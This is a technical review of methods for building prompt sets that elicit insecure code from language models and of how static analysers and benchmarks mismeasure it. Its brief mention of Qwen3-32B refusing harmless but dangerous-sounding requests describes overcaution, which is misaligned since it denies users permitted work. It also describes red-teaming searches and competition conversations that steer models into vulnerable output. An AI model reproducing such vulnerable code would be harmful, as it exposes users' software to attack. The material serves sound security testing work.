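The target models in the main experiments were Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and CodeLlama-7B. The new tasks led to 25 times as much vulnerable code as the standard dataset. If that factor applies directly to the 0.7%, about 17% of the new tasks produced flagged code. Most still produced none, so step 5 is essential for getting a set of prompts that reliably cause failures.

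Some of the remaining noise came from the ordinary tasks. Several of the JavaScript tasks were questions about existing code, such as how to modify it, and a model may answer these with an explanation instead of a program. Removing such questions before step 3 would avoid wasting effort on tasks that can't be tested.

### Starting from MITRE's examples

ProSec's first four steps use no feedback from the target model. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, instead search for prompts on which one particular model fails. They begin with the code examples in MITRE's catalogue:

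1. A language model reads an example and describes what the program is for. Prompts that people wrote for an earlier study of GitHub Copilot serve as a guide to style.
2. The model removes any mention of a vulnerability and, where it can, names a suitable library. It also adds a request for production quality, such as "ensure input is properly sanitized".
3. A program discards prompts that contain telltale words from the weakness's title.
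4. The target model answers each prompt at a temperature of 1.0. Semgrep checks the code, and the prompts that led to flagged code stay in the set.

The result is 500 Python prompts, 20 for each of 25 weaknesses from MITRE's list of the most dangerous ones. Half serve as starting points for a wider search, and the other half are for testing.

Prompts filtered to remove hints drew flagged code more often than scenarios a model had written directly from the weakness descriptions. Einstein and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to resist malicious requests but not to avoid accidental harm. A simpler explanation is that mentioning a weakness in a prompt cues the model to avoid it. Either way, a test set full of security vocabulary would make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

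The researchers also asked frontier models from early 2026 for secure production code and told them which weaknesses the test would cover. On average, Semgrep still detected a weakness in 23% of the answers. More than half of those (12.7% of all answers) also passed the functional tests, so ordinary testing would not have caught them.

But 23% isn't the rate users would see, because step 4 kept only prompts that led to flagged code. For a more realistic comparison, Einstein and colleagues looked at 203 tasks from recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. In 22 of them, or 11%, the changed files had new Semgrep findings after the session. These were different agents working on existing projects, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing. But the recorded sessions show that the problem also occurs when nobody has designed the request to cause it.

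### Rephrasing in a chain

Ten starting prompts per weakness cover few situations, and rewording each one many times would mostly produce near-copies. SecureForge therefore rephrases prompts in a chain, with each new prompt varying the previous one. The generator must write a meaningfully different task that uses the same libraries and skills.

Left alone, such a chain could drift towards prompts that the target model handles safely. SecureForge prevents this with the Metropolis-Hastings rule, a standard method for drawing samples in proportion to some quantity. If x is the current prompt and x′ the proposed one, the rule accepts the move with probability

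min(1, [f(x′) × u(x′) × g(x | x′)] / [f(x) × u(x) × g(x′ | x)])

Here f is the share of the target model's answers that Semgrep flags, u is the probability that a user would send the prompt, and g(x′ | x) is the probability that the generator writes x′ when given x.

Measuring u and g would be very hard, so Einstein and colleagues make two assumptions. They treat all fluent prompts as equally likely to come from a user, and they treat rephrasing as symmetric, so that going from x to x′ is as likely as going back. Both terms then cancel out, which leaves

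min(1, f(x′) / f(x))

Suppose the current prompt has a failure rate of 0.4. SecureForge always accepts a new prompt with a higher rate. It accepts one with a rate of 0.3 with probability 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and one with a rate of 0.1 with probability 0.25. If it rejects the new prompt, the chain keeps the old one and counts it again. The chain therefore mostly visits prompts that often fail, but it can pass through safer ones to reach a new group of failures. Each chain takes three warm-up steps and then 32 counted steps.

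### The two assumptions behind the chain

Rephrasing by a language model is unlikely to be symmetric, because models tend to produce typical text and so turn unusual requests into common ones far more often than the reverse. Suppose a generator turns an unusual prompt with a failure rate of 0.4 into a common one with a rate of 0.3 in 10% of attempts, and makes the opposite change in only 1%. The full rule would accept the move to the common prompt with probability (0.3 × 0.01) / (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.075. The simplified rule accepts it with probability 0.75, ten times as often. Over many steps, the chain drifts towards the kinds of prompt the generator most often writes, and loses the variety it was supposed to preserve.

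The assumption about users can also leave many contrived requests in the finished collection. If a proposed prompt causes failures twice as often as the current one but is 100 times less likely to come from a user, the full rule would accept it only 2% of the time, while the simplified rule always accepts it. Li and colleagues' objective for their investigator models includes a term for how probable a prompt is as text, and SecureForge could add a similar term for open models.

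The prompts are still useful despite both problems. Semgrep checks the target model's answers to every prompt, so the evidence for each recorded failure doesn't depend on how the chain found it. The assumptions do matter if someone claims that the prompts represent the full range of a model's failures.

The failure rates are also rough estimates. SecureForge samples answers to a prompt until the variance of its estimate falls below 0.015, which takes about 15 answers if the prompt fails half the time. The standard error can still be as high as 12 percentage points, so a measured drop from 0.4 to 0.3 may be chance.

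The chain was up to twice as successful as plain rewording of the original prompts at finding new prompts that led to vulnerable code. Plain rewording dropped the acceptance rule and also returned to the original prompt each time, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the rule.

The chain can also bring back the hints that the earlier filters removed. A prompt that asks for insecure code has a very high failure rate, so the rule will readily accept it. A sample failing prompt in the released toolkit's documentation shows what this would look like. It asks for a web app that "concatenates user input directly into SQL query strings", although the starting prompt had asked for proper sanitisation. A tester should therefore reapply the hint filter after the search, and also remove the repeated prompts that rejected moves leave behind.

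### Starting from insecure code

Existing insecure code shows a generator one place where a weakness occurred, while a description of the weakness leaves the generator to come up with one. Hajipour, Hassler and colleagues made early use of insecure code in *CodeLMSec* (2023). They showed a code model a few vulnerable examples and had it write the opening lines of programs that would lead to similar code. Other models then completed these programs, and CodeQL checked the results. The collected prompts are still used as a test set.

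In PurpCode, Liu and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They first collected 91,974 pieces of code from three sources and kept only those in which an analyser confirmed a weakness:

| Source | Collected | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSV, a database of known vulnerabilities in open-source software | 8,005 | 1,934 | 24.2% |
| Existing research datasets | 64,685 | 2,869 | 4.4% |
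| Code that a model wrote to break documented security rules | 19,284 | 2,485 | 12.9% |
| Total | 91,974 | 7,288 | 7.9% |

For the first source, they used the record of each repair to recover the code as it was before the fix. Most of the second source was about 58,000 snippets that DeepSeek-R1 had translated into Python, mainly from C and C++. CodeGuru confirmed a weakness in only 3% of these translations. One likely reason is that many flaws in C involve memory, which Python manages automatically.

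The third source covers rules that had few examples in the other two, including some rules for Amazon's cloud services. DeepSeek-R1 used the documentation of these rules to write code that broke them. This added five CWEs, for a total of 90. With the translated and generated snippets included, fewer than half of the confirmed seeds are code that people wrote in Python.

Next comes a step called Vul2Prompt, which adapts OSS-Instruct's idea of writing a task from a piece of code. DeepSeek-R1 receives a confirmed snippet, an explanation of its weaknesses and one of three strategies. It writes several prompts in the same conversation and has to make each one differ from those before it. Together, the strategies produced about 69,000 prompts:

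| Strategy | Prompts | What the request contains |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 26,000 | A description of a program to write |
| Continuation | 21,000 | A harmless beginning of a program, which the model has to finish |
| Processing | 21,000 | Code that is already insecure, which the model has to change or extend |

Continuation is useful because people often ask for help with a half-written program. For instance, the natural next step after building a file path is to open the file, and the model's code may not close it if an error occurs. The request contains no mistake, so any weakness in the new code comes from the model.

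The processing prompts are harder to interpret. In one example, the user supplies a class for handling browser cookies, with a security setting off by default, and asks the model to complete the class. An analyser may flag the answer just because it repeats the user's code. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these prompts ask a model only to repeat insecure code or to repair part of it. A fair test would count only weaknesses that were not already in the user's code.

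Even the instruction prompts need sorting, because the labels "implicit" and "explicit" aren't always right. One prompt that Liu and colleagues label implicit tells the model to write part of a user's cloud credentials to a log, which is itself the weakness. The generator's instructions for the explicit prompts were to make a secure solution difficult or impractical, so those prompts are suitable only for training.

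The analyser confirmed the weaknesses in the seeds, but a prompt written from a seed may not lead a model to write code with the same weakness. Anyone who uses prompts from this collection should first run them on the target model.

### Inferring a project from real code

A prompt that stays close to its seed often describes the same narrow function. In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) add a step between the seed and the prompt. Their method, SecCoderX, starts from PrimeVul and R2Vul, two datasets built to train vulnerability detectors. The code in such datasets usually comes from real security fixes, but the datasets don't include the request that could have led to it.

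SecCoderX first has Gemini 2.5 Pro read a vulnerable snippet and suggest several software projects in which similar code could occur. For example, a function that builds an SQL query by joining strings could belong to a login service, an admin panel or a reporting tool. A program then picks a programming language at random, and a language model writes a coding task that fits the project and is likely to lead to the same weakness.

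The seed therefore supplies the weakness and a realistic setting, while the task is new. This gives more variety than rewording one request, because a login service and a reporting tool need different programs. The approach also helps with rare weaknesses. The researchers asked for ten projects per snippet if a CWE had fewer than 1,000 vulnerable samples, and five otherwise. They then drew up to 1,000 projects for each CWE, which produced about 24,000 prompts for 24 CWEs in five languages.

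Choosing the language at random wastes some prompts. For example, a task in Java, JavaScript or Python, three of the five languages, will rarely produce code that writes past the end of a block of memory, since these languages manage memory automatically. A tester can avoid this by listing the suitable languages for each CWE in advance.

Wu and colleagues used the prompts for training and removed those that the target model first answered with fewer than five lines of code. This check removes trivial tasks but doesn't select for failures. As with Vul2Prompt, a tester would still have to find out which prompts make a given model write insecure code.

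### Coverage, realism and cost

The four methods compare as follows:

| Method | Prompts | Weaknesses | Languages | Main expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProSec | About 2,000 per CWE | 12 CWEs in one released dataset | 5 | About $5 per CWE |
| SecureForge | 500, plus those from the chains | 25 CWEs | Python | Many answers from the target model |
| Vul2Prompt | 69,000 | 90 CWEs | Python | Collecting and checking seeds |
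| SecCoderX | 24,000 | 24 CWEs | 5 | Two stages of calls to a strong model |

Vul2Prompt covers by far the most weaknesses, but the number of CWEs doesn't show how evenly the prompts cover them. Files and connections that a program fails to close are among the most common patterns in its seeds, and these often cause crashes or slowdowns rather than give an attacker access. ProSec and SecCoderX set a target or a limit for each CWE, so common weaknesses can't crowd out the rest. All four also depend on their checkers, so a weakness that the analyser has no rule for will never appear in the results.

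Among the methods that use code, SecCoderX probably has the most realistic tasks, because each task has a plausible project behind it and each seed comes from a vulnerability dataset. ProSec's tasks start from ordinary requests, and it has the clearest rules against hints. Vul2Prompt has real code behind many of its prompts, but its generator was instructed to make the target model fail and to hide that aim, which can lead to odd requirements. Only SecureForge also examined real sessions with coding agents, and any of the other methods would benefit from the same comparison.

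The work needed to get a seed for Vul2Prompt depends heavily on the seed's source. For each usable snippet, Liu and colleagues had to check about four from the OSV database, about eight that a model wrote to break a rule, or more than 30 that were translated. Each translated snippet also needed a call to DeepSeek-R1. Someone repeating the work for Python should probably leave the translations out.

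The chains account for most of the computation in SecureForge. With 250 starting prompts, 35 steps each and about 15 answers per step, a full search could take up to about 130,000 answers from one target model. A group that runs a 7-billion-parameter model on its own hardware can afford this more easily than one that pays for every answer. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost of preparing a model at $150, but their figures of 50 million tokens at $15 per million come to $750. They also report a collection of 80,000 prompts, while 250 chains of 32 steps would produce 8,000. The larger number may be the total for all ten models they tested.

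ProSec's method is a good starting point for a tester with a small budget, since it costs little and its prompts work for any number of models. If those prompts turn out too uniform, inferring projects from real code is worth the extra calls. A search like SecureForge's makes sense once the tester knows of a failure in one model and wants to find more like it.

### Insecure-code rates by model size

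SecureForge tested models ranging from CodeLlama-7B and Qwen2.5-Coder (7B and 14B) to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It tested each model on prompts chosen for that model's own failures, so the results can't show which model is safest.

Xu and colleagues gave five models at the small end the same 694 prompts from CyberSecEval, Meta's test set for insecure code, and sampled several answers to each. The table shows the percentage of answers with a weakness, before any security training:

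| Model | Parameters | C | C++ | Java | JavaScript | Python | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 66.8 | 32.9 | 53.0 | 47.9 | 34.7 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 3 billion | 74.0 | 31.5 | 69.0 | 56.1 | 35.1 | 53.1 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 72.2 | 30.3 | 63.6 | 52.2 | 34.6 | 50.6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 73.5 | 34.0 | 63.4 | 57.1 | 35.2 | 52.6 |
| CodeLlama | 7 billion | 67.2 | 43.6 | 63.5 | 51.1 | 34.8 | 52.0 |

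The smallest model has the lowest average, and the others are within three points of one another. The programming language matters much more than the model. All five models have a rate of about 35% in Python, while in C they range from 67% to 74%. An average over several languages therefore depends heavily on how many prompts are in each, so a tester should always report the languages separately.

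Llama's low rate may reflect weak programming ability rather than safer coding. The model solved only 11% of a set of programming problems in several languages, compared with 44% for Qwen2.5-Coder. An incomplete program may leave out the code that would have contained the weakness.

Wu and colleagues measured whether the code was secure and whether it worked, using one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0. CWEval, their second test set, checks both by running the code. Functionality is the average score for meeting the requirements, and the last column gives the same average with every insecure answer counted as zero. Both scores are averaged over the two test sets, and all figures are percentages.

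| Model | Insecure, CyberSecEval | Insecure, CWEval | Functionality | Functionality of secure answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 35.6 | 76.5 | 39.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 37.6 | 67.2 | 52.4 | 28.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 38.5 | 66.4 | 57.3 | 32.5 |

More than doubling the size of Qwen2.5-Coder changed the insecure rate by less than a point on either test. The larger version was more useful, though, because more of its secure programs worked. CodeLlama-7B did slightly better than the Qwen models on one test and clearly worse on the other, so how two models rank can depend on the prompts and the checker.

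Liu and colleagues' results extend the comparison to much larger models from 2025. Every model received the same general safety instructions. The table gives the percentage of answers that were not secure, with CodeGuru as the checker for CyberSecEval and CodeQL for CodeLMSec:

| Model | CyberSecEval | CodeLMSec |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.9 | 21.9 |
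| Qwen3-235B | 27.7 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5 | 42.2 |
| o4-mini | 35.5 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.1 | 35.9 |

On CyberSecEval, the 14-billion-parameter model did about as well as o4-mini and only three points worse than Claude Sonnet 4. The models differ much more on CodeLMSec, but larger models aren't consistently better. Qwen2.5-32B did worse than the 14B version, while Qwen3-32B, a newer model of the same size, had less than a third as many failures as Qwen2.5-32B. Refusals may explain part of this improvement, since Qwen3-32B was also the most likely of these seven models to refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous, but better training probably explains more of it.

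This evidence doesn't clearly show that small models write insecure code more often than large ones when both answer the same requests. By contrast, most small models did much worse than large ones on invented packages. A package name is a fact that a larger model is more likely to remember, whereas insecure ways of building a query or a web page are common in the code that models of every size learn from. Small models do write fewer programs that are both secure and working, which is the more useful measure for choosing a model.

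## Judging whether the prompts measure the failure

A high elicitation rate doesn't always mean the model is at fault. The checker may have flagged safe code, or the prompts may have asked for the weakness. Other mistakes make a model look safer than it is, such as using a checker that accepts programs that don't work.

### What static analysers miss

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) compared two common analysers with human reviewers on 1,080 Python programs. GPT-4o wrote the programs for 108 tasks, each aimed at one weakness from the CWE list. One reviewer looked for that weakness in every program and another checked one program per task, and the two agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.94). The reviewers found the weakness in 39% of the programs.

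| What counts as a flag | Insecure programs caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both agree | 30% | 76% |
| Either one | about 58% | about 51% |

The last row follows from the other three. Counting a flag from either tool catches only slightly more than Semgrep alone.

Semgrep classified 60% of the programs as secure, almost the same as the human figure of 61%. But it missed about 195 insecure programs and flagged about 205 secure ones, and these errors nearly cancelled out. An overall rate can therefore be right even when the list of failing prompts contains many mistakes.

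A tester can correct the rate by checking some flagged and some unflagged answers by hand:

true rate ≈ F × P + (1 − F) × M

Here F is the share of answers the analyser flags, P is the share of those flags that are correct, and M is the share of unflagged answers that are insecure. For CodeQL, the corrected rate is 0.20 × 0.67 + 0.80 × 0.32 = 0.39, compared with an uncorrected rate of 0.20. P and M depend on the prompts and the model, so the tester has to estimate them again whenever either changes.

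Analysers can do far worse than this. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) ran Semgrep and Bandit, a Python analyser, on code from three models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. On SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks with security tests, 62% to 87% of the working programs failed at least one security test. The analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those insecure programs, because many of the weaknesses have no code pattern that a rule could match.

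RiskyPy is a set of 73 tasks whose builders kept only tasks that led to flagged code. On these tasks, the analysers caught 80% to 94% of the insecure programs, but they also flagged 76% to 90% of all working programs. Between 48% and 61% of the flagged programs were insecure, compared with 46% to 58% of all working programs, so a flag was very weak evidence that a program was insecure.

A language model judged security in that test, but human judgement wasn't fully reliable either. Two experienced engineers agreed on only 33 of 50 programs, mainly because one was stricter. Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers probably agreed more because they looked for one named weakness at a time, which is the better way to check programs by hand.

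*Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports a much better result for CodeQL, which agreed with manual inspection on 37 of 40 outputs. People had inspected and corrected the CodeQL queries for that benchmark, so a checker can be reliable when it is well fitted. The paper reports that CodeQL caught 90.5% of insecure outputs, but this is probably too optimistic because CodeQL had flagged half of the sample. If it flagged only 10% of answers, and its error rates among flagged and unflagged answers stayed the same, it would catch about 51% of the insecure ones.

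### Why analysers raise false alarms

To avoid missing a weakness, analysers often assume that a program can take every path through its code. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes how this goes wrong when user input passes through a list. A short Python version could look like this:

```python
values = ["safe", name, "also safe"]
values.pop(0)                      # removes the first item
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM items WHERE itemname = '" + values[1] + "'")
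```

After the first item is removed, `values[1]` is always "also safe", so the user's text never reaches the database. An analyser that doesn't track list positions detects only that `name` went into the list and something from the list went into the query, so it reports SQL injection.

The task can also cause false alarms. BaxBench, a test set of web applications, requires each server to accept connections from outside its container so that the tests can reach it, and a Semgrep rule flags that setting. Partly for this reason, flags did not help Lunghi and colleagues identify which applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash were exploitable. Real attacks succeeded against 38.6% of the flagged applications and 41.0% of all the working ones.

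Liu and colleagues replaced CyberSecEval's original checker with CodeGuru because the original matches patterns in the code, which can give inaccurate results. CodeGuru has 131 documented detectors for Python and analyses the program more thoroughly to reduce false alarms. The team also ignored findings below medium severity. These choices should make each flag more trustworthy, but they don't help with weaknesses for which CodeGuru has no detector.

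A tester should also not use the same analyser both to improve a model and to judge the result. When Lunghi and colleagues passed analysers' alerts back to models, the share of working programs without alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons on RiskyPy. When measured by the separate judge, the gain in working, secure programs was significant in only two of those comparisons.

### Code that passes because it doesn't work

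*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) points out that a model can avoid every weakness by writing a program that does nothing. A high score on a test that checks only security can therefore be misleading. SafeCoder training raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on CodeLMSec, where CodeQL checks only security, from 39.6% to 97.9%. But it lowered the model's score on the Python part of CWEval, which also requires the code to work, from 48.0% to 20.0%.

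In January 2026, Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, audited three methods for making models write secure code. SVEN adds a learned prefix to the prompt, SafeCoder retrains the model (here CodeLlama-7B), and PromSec has GPT-3.5 revise code until an analyser finds no more weaknesses. The researchers gave all three the same kind of Python tasks, from a benchmark whose unit tests cover both function and security. For code completion they used 67 tasks with ten answers each. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o then judged the code as well. All figures are percentages of the answers the researchers expected to get:

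| Result | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure according to CodeQL | 66.3 | 64.8 | 98.5 |
| Secure according to Bandit | 61.2 | 54.6 | 80.7 |
| Secure according to GPT-4o | 7.0 | 10.1 | 20.6 |
| Working and secure according to the unit tests | 5.8 | 3.0 | 13.3 |
| Code that didn't work | 46.0 | 37.0 | 60.0 |
| No code at all | 20.6 | 26.6 | 0 |

The audit's main finding, that static analysers overstated security 7 to 21 times, comes from dividing CodeQL's figures by those from the unit tests. But the two checks measure different things, since CodeQL doesn't test whether code works, and much of the gap comes from broken programs. The audit also reports that 37% to 60% of "secure" outputs didn't work, but in the table those are shares of all expected answers. Among the programs the methods actually produced, about 50% to 58% didn't work for SafeCoder and SVEN, and 60% for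 PromSec.

In one case, PromSec wrote a function to read data from a web request, but the function crashed because it treated the request as a different kind of object. CodeQL, Bandit and GPT-4o all rated it secure. In another, PromSec wrote a sound script for generating an encryption key but didn't put it inside the function the task named, so the tests failed to locate it. The script didn't follow the request, but it wasn't insecure. Einstein and colleagues avoid such mismatches by showing the target model the functional tests.

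Tessa and colleagues also applied a strict consensus rule, under which a program counts as secure only if all three checkers and the unit tests accept it. This helps catch flaws that a single check would miss, but it also lowers the score, because a false alarm from any one check is enough to reject a good program. If each of the four checks independently rejected 10% of good programs, only about 66% of good programs would pass.

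The published consensus scores are 7.0% for SVEN, 10.2% for SafeCoder and 15.5% for PromSec. All three are higher than the unit-test scores, which is impossible if a program must also pass the unit tests to count. The exact scores therefore deserve little weight, but an error of a few points can't explain the gap between 98.5% and 13.3%. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) also found that nearly all such methods failed to increase the share of answers that both worked and were secure.

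*SoK* (2026), a survey of secure code generation, concludes that much of the security reported in this field is a property of the checker rather than the code. A tester should report four shares of the model's responses instead of one combined score: no code, broken code, working but insecure code, and code that is both working and secure.

### Prompts that failed by luck

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 prompts. The target model writes insecure code 5% of the time on 900 of them and 60% of the time on the other 100, so the true average is 10.5%. If the tester samples one answer per prompt and keeps only the prompts that produced insecure code, about 105 remain, roughly 45 from the 900 and 60 from the other 100.

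The model has failed once on every prompt in the new set, so the answers already collected give a failure rate of 100%. If the model answers the same prompts again, it will fail on about 2 of the 45 and 36 of the 60, a rate of about 36%.

Sampling more answers before choosing helps only with a suitable threshold:

| Rule for keeping a prompt | Prompts kept | From the failure-prone group | Rate on new answers |
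|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10.5% |
| Fails on its only answer | 105 | 60 | 36% |
| Fails at least once in 20 answers | about 677 | 100 | 13% |
| Fails at least 10 times in 20 answers | about 87 | 87 | 60% |

Keeping every prompt that produces at least one failure in 20 answers is a poor rule, because most prompts with a 5% failure rate meet it. Requiring ten failures removes nearly all of those prompts, but also removes about 13 that belong in the set.

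Generating new answers to a prompt corrects for luck, but not for a checker that makes the same mistake every time. If a task requires a harmless setting that Semgrep flags, the prompt's measured failure rate will be near 100% however often the model answers it. People therefore need to read some answers to the highest-scoring prompts.

### How many answers each prompt needs

SecureForge uses a Beta distribution to decide when it has sampled enough answers to a prompt. This distribution describes how plausible each possible failure rate is, given the results so far. After f failures and s successes, its mean and variance are

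mean = f / (f + s)

variance = (f × s) / [(f + s)² × (f + s + 1)]

Sampling ends when the variance falls below 0.015. With 8 failures in 16 answers, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 64 / (256 × 17) = 0.0147, just under the limit. With 7 failures in 15 answers it would be 0.0156, so the model would have to answer again.

This limit is loose. After 8 failures in 16 answers, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 27% to 73%. Reducing the standard error from 12 percentage points to 5 would take about 100 answers. Prompts that rarely produce failures reach the limit sooner, for example after one failure in eight answers.

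The formula doesn't work for a prompt with no failures, because a Beta distribution needs both numbers above zero. The usual remedy is to add one to each count. A prompt with no failures in 16 answers then has an estimated failure rate of 1/18, or 5.6%, which is more sensible than an estimate of zero.

The precision of a set's average failure rate often depends more on the number of prompts than on the number of answers to each. If a set has 50 prompts with 20 answers each, and 15 prompts always fail while 35 never do, the failure rate is 30%. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a standard error of 1.4 points. But if the prompts stand for a wider range of requests, there are only 50 independent results, and the standard error is about 6.5 points. More answers to the same prompts wouldn't reduce it.

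### Prompts that ask for the weakness

Tessa and colleagues also changed the wording of prompts, which shows the difference between testing what code a model usually writes and testing whether it follows instructions. In one version, they reversed the safety advice in code comments, so that "validate inputs" became "disable input validation". In another, they turned the comments into informal questions like a student's. With a 2-billion-parameter model, SVEN's secure rate was 93.7% on the original prompts and fell by 13 points with the reversed comments and by 9 with the informal questions. SafeCoder's rate fell from 89.0% to 80.6% with the reversed comments and to 86.3% with the informal questions.

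The informal questions are a fair test because a user might well write that way and still expect secure code. The reversed comments are explicit requests for the weakness, so failures on them belong in a separate test of whether the model resists bad requests.

CWEval provides two reference programs for each task. Both do what the task requires, but only one is secure. Writing such a pair is a good way to check a prompt. If a tester can't write the secure program, fulfilling the prompt requires insecure code. If the checker rates both programs the same, it can't measure the failure.

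### Clear and unclear requests

Prompts can also affect security without mentioning it. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, wrote four versions of 165 Python tasks, ranging from a precise specification to a vague request of the kind a beginner might write. None of them contained security advice. Ten models answered, from the small CodeQwen1.5-7B to Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the percentage of working programs that an automatic review, guided by experts' templates, found insecure:

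| Type of weakness | Precise | Mostly clear | Details missing | Vague and contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 49.8 |
| Handling of errors and exceptions | 23.1 | 26.9 | 32.7 | 58.6 |
| Protection such as encryption | 31.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 38.0 |
| Injection | 31.3 | 32.6 | 27.1 | 30.8 |

Failure rates for access control and error handling were much higher when requests were unclear, but the rate for injection hardly changed. The results held when the researchers reworded the prompts without changing how clear they were. On the vaguest access-control tasks, for example, three wordings gave failure rates of 49.8%, 49.8% and 53.0%.

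The sharpest rise comes at the last level, where the prompts also contradict themselves, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise is due to vagueness. The precise prompts may also give away part of the answer, because they describe how to handle errors and invalid input, which the review looks for and the less clear prompts leave out. Ordinary specifications don't cover whether to use a parameterised query, which may be why the rates for injection stayed flat.

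The results are also hard to compare because they include only working code. Fewer programs worked when the requests were unclear, so each column covers a different selection of programs. Comparisons between models have the same problem. CodeQwen1.5-7B had clearly lower rates than Claude Sonnet 4, but as the weaker model, it may have solved mainly the easier tasks. According to a note in the paper, the figures for agreement among the prompt graders are placeholders, so there is no sound evidence yet that the graders judged clarity consistently.

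Two prompt sets can give very different failure rates for the same model just because one is vaguer. A tester should write each task at two or three levels of clarity and report the failure rate for each level.

### Comparing with real requests

The 203 tasks that Einstein and colleagues drew from real coding sessions are a useful comparison set. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 combine everything the user asked for in a long session into one prompt. Claude had to keep every detail, add no requirements and reveal none of the coding agent's solution, and the researchers then checked each task by hand. The prompts preserve what people wanted, but a model answering them doesn't have the original project to work in.

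The original sessions also show why a tester should run the analyser before and after a change. Semgrep reported 209 findings in the changed files after the sessions, but 156 of them were there before and 53 were new. The sessions also removed 21 old findings. A tester who counted every finding reported afterwards would have attributed nearly four times as many problems to the agents as they introduced.

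For ordinary chatbot use, Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WildCode Revisited*, examined 82,843 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT had written code. They note that scenarios invented for a study may not represent what programmers really ask. How often code was insecure varied greatly with the task:

| What the code did | Share with a likely weakness |
|---|---|
| Hashed data, for example to store passwords | about 20% of conversations |
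| Used C or C++ | about 15% |
| Used SQL | 4% to 6%, as the published totals disagree |
| Used random numbers | under 1% |

The models are old, and most of these figures come from simple pattern rules, which have the faults described above. For random numbers, people also read the code to see what it was for, and found that weak random numbers were a security problem in only 17 of 3,032 conversations.

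A test set with 20 prompts for every CWE gives each weakness equal weight, which is sensible for finding out what a model gets wrong. But to measure how often users receive insecure code, the tester has to weight each kind of task by how often it appears in real requests.

### Other models and leaked prompts

If prompts expose a weakness that many models share, they should also cause failures in models that weren't used to choose them. RiskyPy's tasks were selected using two models. When Lunghi and colleagues gave the tasks to three others, Semgrep flagged 74% to 90% of the resulting programs. But only about half of the working programs were judged insecure, so the high rates partly reflect Semgrep's tendency to raise alarms.

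In a competition, university teams wrote conversations to draw unsafe answers from the 8-billion-parameter version of PurpCode. Liu and colleagues later gave 1,000 of these conversations to other models. In the part about code security, five large models, including o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, gave insecure answers 43% to 56% of the time, compared with 28% to 36% on CyberSecEval. Prompts aimed at a small model can therefore expose failures in much larger ones. Some of the difference may come from the conversations having several turns and from their writers trying to cause failures.

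Leakage has the opposite effect, because a model that has trained on the test prompts along with good answers will do better on them than on new requests of the same kind. When Liu and colleagues collected seeds, they excluded code that came from their test sets. They then compared their 69,000 training prompts with the tests using MinHash, which quickly estimates how many short fragments two texts share, and found no prompts with high overlap. Like ROUGE-L, MinHash detects copied wording but not the same task in different words.

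Questions from Stack Overflow are realistic, but Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that models may have been trained on them. Handwritten prompts avoid this problem only until somebody publishes them. A tester should keep some prompts private and write new ones for each round of testing. If a model does much better on the published prompts than on equally difficult private ones, it was likely trained on the published ones.

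### A checklist for the tester

1. Check flagged and unflagged answers by hand, looking for one named weakness at a time.
2. Report refusals, broken code, working but insecure code, and working secure code separately.
3. Measure the failure rate on new answers, sampled after choosing the prompts.
4. Give a margin of error that reflects the number of prompts as well as the number of answers.
5. Write a secure and an insecure program for each prompt, and confirm that the checker can tell them apart.
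6. Vary how clear the requests are, and test the model on real requests too.
7. Try the prompts on at least one model that had no role in selecting them.
8. Look for overlap with the training data, and keep some prompts unpublished.

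## Using the prompts to correct the model

Prompts that reliably make a model write insecure code can also help correct the model. Researchers have trained models to prefer fixed code to flawed code, rewarded them for secure answers, and rewritten the system prompt that comes before every request. In each case they have to set some prompts aside for testing, because a model may improve on the prompts used to correct it without learning to write secure code in general.

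### Training on secure examples

Most later work tries to outperform SafeCoder, a method from 2024. Each of its 465 examples pairs code from before a security fix with the fixed version. Training makes the model more likely to write the fixed version and less likely to write the vulnerable one. The same training run includes ordinary coding tasks, which help keep the model useful. The examples cover weaknesses very unevenly, with 71 for cross-site scripting but one for wrongly set access permissions (CWE-732).

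Li, Rabbi and colleagues (2025) filled such gaps with generated code in *Secure-Instruct*. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs intended to be secure, using MITRE's descriptions of 44 weaknesses. Two static analysers removed the flawed programs, and a model wrote an instruction for each remaining one. This produced 15,600 examples for about $224.

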